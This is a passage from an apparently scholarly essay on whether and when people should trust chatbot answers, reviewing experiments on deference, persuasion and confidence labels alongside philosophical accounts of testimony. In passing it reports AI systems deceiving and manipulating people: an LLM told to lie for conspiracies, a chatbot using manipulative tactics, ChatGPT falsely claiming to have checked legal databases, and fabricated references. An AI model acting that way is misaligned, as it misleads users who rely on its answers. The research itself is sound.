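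People seem to have deferred more in these experiments than in Mercier's evidence, where they moved only a third of the way towards someone else's estimate. This may be because the people in Mercier's evidence had already made an estimate of their own, while few people have any idea what colour the turtle is. With no beliefs to test the answer against, participants here had to judge the source, and they knew only that it was an AI. This can't be the whole explanation, since some participants gave up answers they would have got right.

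Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their experiments varied only whether an AI answer was available, so they don't test the effect of fluency. No participant saw the same wrong answer in halting prose or heard it from a person, so any ready answer might have had the same effect.

They also argue that following the AI cannot have been sensible delegation, because it was usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that. When the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to models like these could reasonably have expected a good answer. It is not yet known whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct. Giving it up would often be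 an improvement in that case.

### Evidence that people stay on guard

In a preregistered experiment, 1,059 people received information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from either a scientist or a chatbot. Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy and the scientist's information as more credible. So people do take account of who is speaking, and chatbots don't simply switch off source vigilance. This comparison can't show whether people trust the chatbot too much, because they could trust it less than a scientist and still more than it deserves.

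People's stated trust in an adviser may also be a poor guide to how much that adviser influences them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett studied advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than LLMs, yet the LLMs persuaded them just as much.

Maynard opens his paper with a similar puzzle. He cites a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. He offers bypass as a reason AI might succeed where propaganda and advertising mostly fail.

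Hackenburg and colleagues favour another explanation, that LLMs persuade by supplying many relevant claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also cite evidence for this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. On this view, people are weighing arguments, as Mercier says they do, and a model can produce more arguments on the spot than most people can.

Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It shifted average belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against it. But large changes of mind were more common among those who heard the case against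 the conspiracy, and later corrections reversed the effect of the case for it.

When the researchers told the model to provide only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The instruction barred it from inventing or distorting evidence but presumably left its writing just as fluent, so fluency alone is unlikely to explain most of its earlier persuasiveness.

That favours the explanation from evidence, but source vigilance is still relevant, because people who accept an invented fact as a premise are trusting the model. To find out how much style adds, researchers would have to keep the claims the same and vary only the writing.

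### Remedies that researchers have tested

Paying people for accuracy helps somewhat. In the third experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised their share of right answers from 11% to 16%. Paid participants also declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without the AI.

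Under the payment rule, participants could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Judging from the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, paid participants without the AI lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, while those with it lost about 36 cents. Small incentives thus left most of the problem in place. Marcoccia and colleagues note a parallel in older automation research, where people made fewer errors when held accountable for accuracy.

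*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) gives some evidence that a general warning need not make readers doubt everything. In an experiment with 419 people, a warning about hallucinations lowered the perceived accuracy of hallucinated content, whether the errors were minor or major, but did not significantly change the perceived accuracy of genuine content.

A companion to the sunscreen experiment, with 508 participants in Germany, found no significant effect from a disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain data sources. Because the chatbot's information was correct, the disclaimer's failure to lower its credibility did no harm. The result is weak evidence about whether the disclaimer would have helped people reject false information.

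Labels that show how confident a model is have a more serious weakness. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a single answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including advice to water a snake plant every day. Each group saw the answer with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing extra.

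Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. The confidence indicator made about as much difference. Among people who saw one, ratings averaged 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence, although the researchers had set the indicators independently of whether the answer was right. High confidence did not raise ratings of correct answers significantly more than ratings of wrong ones.

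Medical answers got lower accuracy ratings than the others, which fits Maynard's expectation that high stakes make people more careful. But this caution, too, applied to correct and incorrect answers alike.

The type of indicator mattered little, and people who saw one often gave much the same ratings as people who saw none. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, which rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. The experiment suggests that an unreliable indicator would mislead people, but it doesn't show how much a reliable one would help, because the indicators were unrelated to accuracy.

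Even a reliable confidence indicator would need explaining. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to.

People can check an answer against other sources without relying on the model's confidence, but they may do so less often than they say. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they verify answers at least some of the time. Jaidka and Cai cite a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. Participants clicked a source cited in an AI-generated summary on only 1% of the visits where a summary appeared. People can check answers in other ways, but opening a cited source is usually the easiest.

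Liao and Sundar also tested ways of prompting people to verify. Some participants saw only an icon warning that information might be wrong, some had an optional verification button, and some had to click the button to continue. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked when they had the choice. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among those who clicked. People who choose to click may be more sceptical to begin with, so the button may not explain all of the drop in trust.

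*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a separate program that monitors a conversation and alerts the user when a chatbot seems to be using manipulative tactics. Participants planned a trip and did research for a work presentation. They followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the program, compared with 53.7% when alerts appeared at the moment of manipulation. Another version also made people write a response to the alert. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", a technique meant to make people think before they rely on an AI. Maynard mentions cognitive forcing as a possible way to preserve vigilance. Participants using that version followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rate with no program or with the alert alone.

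## Whether AI output is testimony, and when to believe it

Experiments can measure how readily people believe a chatbot, but they can't show when people should. Philosophers usually approach that question through testimony, which means telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word. If a chatbot can give testimony, readers might judge its answers much as they judge a person's; otherwise, they need some other reason to believe them.

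### What testimony requires

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus gives the example of a student who mentions being from Vermont. Anyone who believes the student assumes that the student knows where they are from and is sincere. Knowledge and sincerity correspond closely to the competence and benevolence that people look for in source vigilance.

Some philosophers add that a speaker has to answer for the claim. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, illustrate this with Sam, who takes his daughter's temperature. The thermometer's makers may vouch for the device in general, but not for today's reading of 38.2°C. When Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she vouches for that claim.

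By these standards, a chatbot does not testify. Magnus argues that it has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can neither know anything nor be sincere, since sincerity means saying what one believes. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, add that nobody can hold a machine to account for what it produces. They conclude that a machine's assertions can justify a belief only when one or more people accept responsibility for them.

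Human testimony doesn't always meet these standards either. Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately without believing it, and whose pupils still learn from the lesson. Freiman and Miller describe a constable who wonders how his wife Betty is. A paperboy and two neighbours relay his question to her and bring back the answer, "She's fine." The paperboy vouches only for having repeated the message correctly, but Betty, at the other end of the chain, knew the answer. When a chatbot invents a fact, there is no one at the other end who knew it.

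### How much evidence a hearer needs

Philosophers also disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) gives an example in which a friend with a long record of honesty says that the main road is closed. In another version, the speaker is a new neighbour the hearer knows nothing about. Reductionists, who often trace their view to David Hume, think the hearer may believe only the friend, because a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Elizabeth Fricker, a modern reductionist, calls it gullible to presume that a speaker is trustworthy. Anti-reductionists think the hearer may believe the neighbour too, unless there is a reason to doubt what the neighbour says.

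A reductionist who consults a chatbot therefore needs evidence, other than its fluency, that it is reliable on this kind of question. The implications of anti-reductionism are less clear. If default trust applies only to speakers who can know things and be sincere, a chatbot may not qualify. If it also applies to chatbots, users who know that chatbots invent facts may already have a reason to doubt them. But human speakers also make mistakes, so the strength of that reason depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The two theories differ most over users who have never heard that chatbots invent facts. Anti-reductionism might excuse their trust, while reductionism would not.

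DuVall concludes that immediate, automatic trust in an LLM is unjustified under the prominent theories of testimony, although an LLM can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances.

### What AI output might be instead

Several philosophers have proposed other ways to understand AI output, with different implications for what a reader should check. Freiman and Miller call a machine's words "quasi-testimony" if its makers designed it to produce them in a way that people experience much like testimony, and if the words meet a standard similar to the one for a human speaker in that setting. An automated airport announcement is a typical case. Passengers understand it as they would an employee's announcement, and they expect the airport to keep it accurate.

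On this view, a reader should ask what standard the makers hold the system to and whether they maintain it. Both questions are easy to answer for departure times but much harder for a chatbot that covers any subject. Freiman and Miller wrote before ChatGPT, and some of the differences they listed between machine output and human testimony no longer hold, such as that machines follow scripts and cannot joke. They said the notion would need rethinking if machines changed in these ways.

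Ori Freiman has called the beliefs people get from chatbots "technology-based". They come from a machine, as a thermometer reading does, but in sentences, as a person's testimony does. The reader therefore has to consider both how the system works and whether the particular claim is credible. Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024) offers a related concept, "AI-testimony", for statements that seem like a person's but that a machine generates and delivers with no human directly involved.

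Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, stay closer to the comparison with instruments. They want users to match their trust to how trustworthy the system is, but point out that this is difficult when users can't see the training data or follow the algorithm. In March 2023 one of them asked Google and ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted. Google's search page gave 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802.

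Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that people who talk with a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe. On this view, its outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful", yet users can learn from them. Similarly, if we pretend that Italy is a boot, we can tell someone roughly where a town is by saying it's on the heel. Mallory's account explains how people can converse with something that means nothing by its words, but, as Magnus notes, it does not settle whether to believe the output. To decide that, users have to set the pretence aside and ask what connects the output to the facts.

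C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of trust that is an unquestioning attitude, in which people rely on a person or an object without deliberating about it. Any checking has to happen before they adopt it. Magnus thinks nobody should take this attitude toward a chatbot, because believing one calls for reflection. Maynard fears something close to this attitude, but thinks people may slip into it without deciding to.

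Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much, because people can't use a definition of AI-testimony to decide which of two chatbots to believe. Bell suggests treating an AI as if it were a human testifier, while accepting that it probably isn't one, and dropping the comparison wherever their differences matter. People choosing between human experts look at their track records and biases, and at whether other experts agree. Bell argues that these checks work for AI too, because they indicate how likely a source is to be right, whether or not it has beliefs.

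We can judge an AI by a feature we use to judge people only if whatever makes that feature informative in people is also present in the AI. A record of correct answers meets this condition. Fluency fails it if, as Maynard argues, fluency is an "honest non-signal", a real trait that doesn't carry the information it would in a person. Agreement among chatbots may also fail it, because chatbots trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

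### Magnus's five ways of judging a source

Magnus considers five methods people use to judge claims online, and argues that chatbots undermine each of them. His examples come from 2023, mostly from ChatGPT 3.5, which could not look anything up. Current chatbots can search the web and link to what they find, which weakens his objections to relying on authority and to comparing sources. His objection to judging by style is as strong as before, and his other two objections still partly hold.

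People often accept a claim on authority, because it comes from an established source. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be such a source, because it has a model of how people write but no model of the world they write about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

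A chatbot that can search such a database can link to the opinion itself, so the reader can rely on the court's authority instead of the chatbot's. This works only if the link is genuine and the page supports the claim. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a frontier model drafted without grounding them in the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that search and other tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". Even if that is true, a reader who opens a genuine source can learn whether the answer is right.

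A plausible style adds credibility, as when an account of particle physics reads as though a physicist wrote it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans call command of a field's language "interactional expertise" and the ability to do the field's work "contributory expertise". Magnus argues that the two tend to go together in people but not in chatbots. Maynard makes nearly the same point about fluency. Letting a chatbot search for sources does not help, because it can misread a source and still summarise it in perfect prose.

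Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea about science that only a handful of papers mention by that name. It answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can tell from the thesis's name alone that Popper and Lewis are wrong. Magnus concludes that readers can reject a chatbot's answer for being implausible but should not accept one for being plausible, because a chatbot gives no sign of when it is guessing.

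Rejecting absurd answers still works, though it presumably catches fewer errors as models make fewer blatant mistakes. Some models now decline most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, so the claim that chatbots give no sign of guessing is too strong. A plausible answer from such a model deserves more belief because of the model's record, not because the answer is plausible.

Magnus uses "calibration" to mean testing a source on what a reader already knows and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about a thesis related to inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, it answered that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk and then how the thesis was connected to it, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs that were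 often terrible. Its account of inductive risk could be quite good, so a reader who knew that topic would have been encouraged to believe the part that was wrong.

A chatbot with search might find one of the few relevant papers and get the thesis right. But the newer models' failure on the hardest film question suggests that correct answers to familiar questions are still weak evidence that a chatbot will answer obscure ones correctly.

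**Sampling** means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that anyone who is going to consult traditional sources doesn't need a chatbot. But a chatbot with search is useful here, because it can find those sources and make them quick to compare. Readers still have to count two chatbots that rely on the same web page as one source. Magnus also predicted that people would often go no further than the chatbot's answer. The browsing study described earlier, in which people rarely clicked on a source cited in an AI summary, suggests that he was right.

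### Whether a track record is enough

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so a source can justify belief without being sincere. The philosopher Ernest Sosa treats testimony as a kind of knowledge from instruments. People can learn where they are from a GPS device without knowing how it works, because it reliably indicates the truth, and Sosa thinks they learn from speakers for the same reason. On this view, people could also learn from a chatbot that is reliable enough, even though it has no beliefs.

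Magnus replies that no single figure describes how reliable a chatbot is. A figure for ChatGPT says nothing about Gemini, and developers may alter either one between a user's visits. Accuracy also depends on the topic and on how the user words the prompt, as the James-Rudner-Douglas example showed. To take invented numbers, suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time on common topics, which make up nine-tenths of the questions it gets, and 59% of the time on rare ones. Its overall accuracy is

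0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

A user who relies on the 95% figure when asking about rare topics will expect one wrong answer in 20 but get about eight.

This is a good objection to relying on one overall score, but it doesn't rule out relying on track records. Human experts' reliability also varies by topic, and people allow for this by trusting a cardiologist about hearts but not about tax. Testers can likewise measure how reliable a particular version of a chatbot is on a particular subject. The effect of wording is harder to deal with, because nobody can test every way of asking a question.

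Freiman and Miller argue that even the best instruments are reliable only because people maintain them. The world's standard time comes from a weighted average of several imperfect atomic clocks, which scientists recalibrate when they drift too far apart. Similarly, a chatbot's reliability needs to be retested whenever its developers change the model.

Reliabilists also disagree with others about whether readers must know a source's track record. Sosa requires only that the source be reliable. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds that trust in an instrument is only as good as the user's own grounds for trusting it, such as having seen it work. Goldberg's condition is closer to calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the evidence of a source's reliability.

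### Who should do the checking

*In Trust We Trust* (Levy, 2022) argues that people who are deceived have not necessarily been careless. In one of its cases, the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin invented an anonymous anthropology professor on Twitter, then claimed that she had died of COVID-19 in 2020. Some people who were fooled later said they should have known, because the professor had used stock photographs and had sometimes answered questions addressed to McLaughlin. Levy replies that a real professor protecting her identity might have done the same.

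Levy distinguishes implicit vigilance, which runs in the background and leaves trust intact, from explicit checking, which tends to destroy it. People who look for signs of deceit find them everywhere, because shyness can look like evasion and friendliness like manipulation. They may reject more honest speakers than frauds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 speakers in 1,000 are frauds, and that suspicious hearers catch 8 of them but also reject a tenth of the honest speakers, or 99 people. Levy concludes that people in a well-functioning network should trust by default and rely on the network, including institutions such as peer review, to filter out most deception.

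Only some of Levy's argument about people applies to chatbots. Checking a chatbot's answer does not betray a friendship, and chatbots may make errors far more often than academics commit fraud. People also implicitly watch for signs of insincerity, ill will and incompetence, and polished text may show none of these even when it is wrong. But Levy's point about time still applies, since nobody has time to verify everything they rely on.

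Levy's defence of default trust also assumes a network that catches mistakes, and someone alone with a chatbot, asking about a diet for example, may not have one. Kubsch describes a physicist who did. He used AI to finish in two weeks a calculation that would otherwise have taken months, checked the steps that he had the expertise to doubt, and then submitted the work to a journal, where reviewers could look for anything he had missed.

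Kubsch therefore wants the reader's own vigilance to be the main safeguard. A school can provide a trustworthy AI tutor, but students will also use commercial systems built to hold their attention, where the tutor's protections won't apply but a habit of vigilance would still help. Readers can't hand the job to another AI either, because they would then have to decide whether to believe that one. Kubsch proposes that teachers begin by prompting students to check claims and pointing out which ones deserve a second look, then gradually withdraw this help.

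Kubsch takes the objection from Yang and colleagues, who argue that making individuals responsible has worked badly for other digital harms and does not address the commercial incentives that lead companies to build systems people trust too easily. Kubsch accepts this diagnosis and says that education cannot change how companies train their models, but he replies that some errors will get through even if regulation improves the models. He regards education and regulation as complementary.

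This is a good reason for schools to teach vigilance whatever companies do, but a weaker reason to make readers the main safeguard, because by Kubsch's own account they can catch only errors that conflict with something they know. He expects that giving every student in a class the same AI would widen the gap between the better and the less well prepared. He doesn't blame readers who believe a false claim that nothing they know gives them reason to doubt, a view close to Levy's. Readers who notice that they can't judge a claim can ask someone who can, or leave the question open, but then they lose the time they had hoped to save. Developers can test thousands of answers on a subject before release, and any errors they remove are gone for every user, including those who never check.
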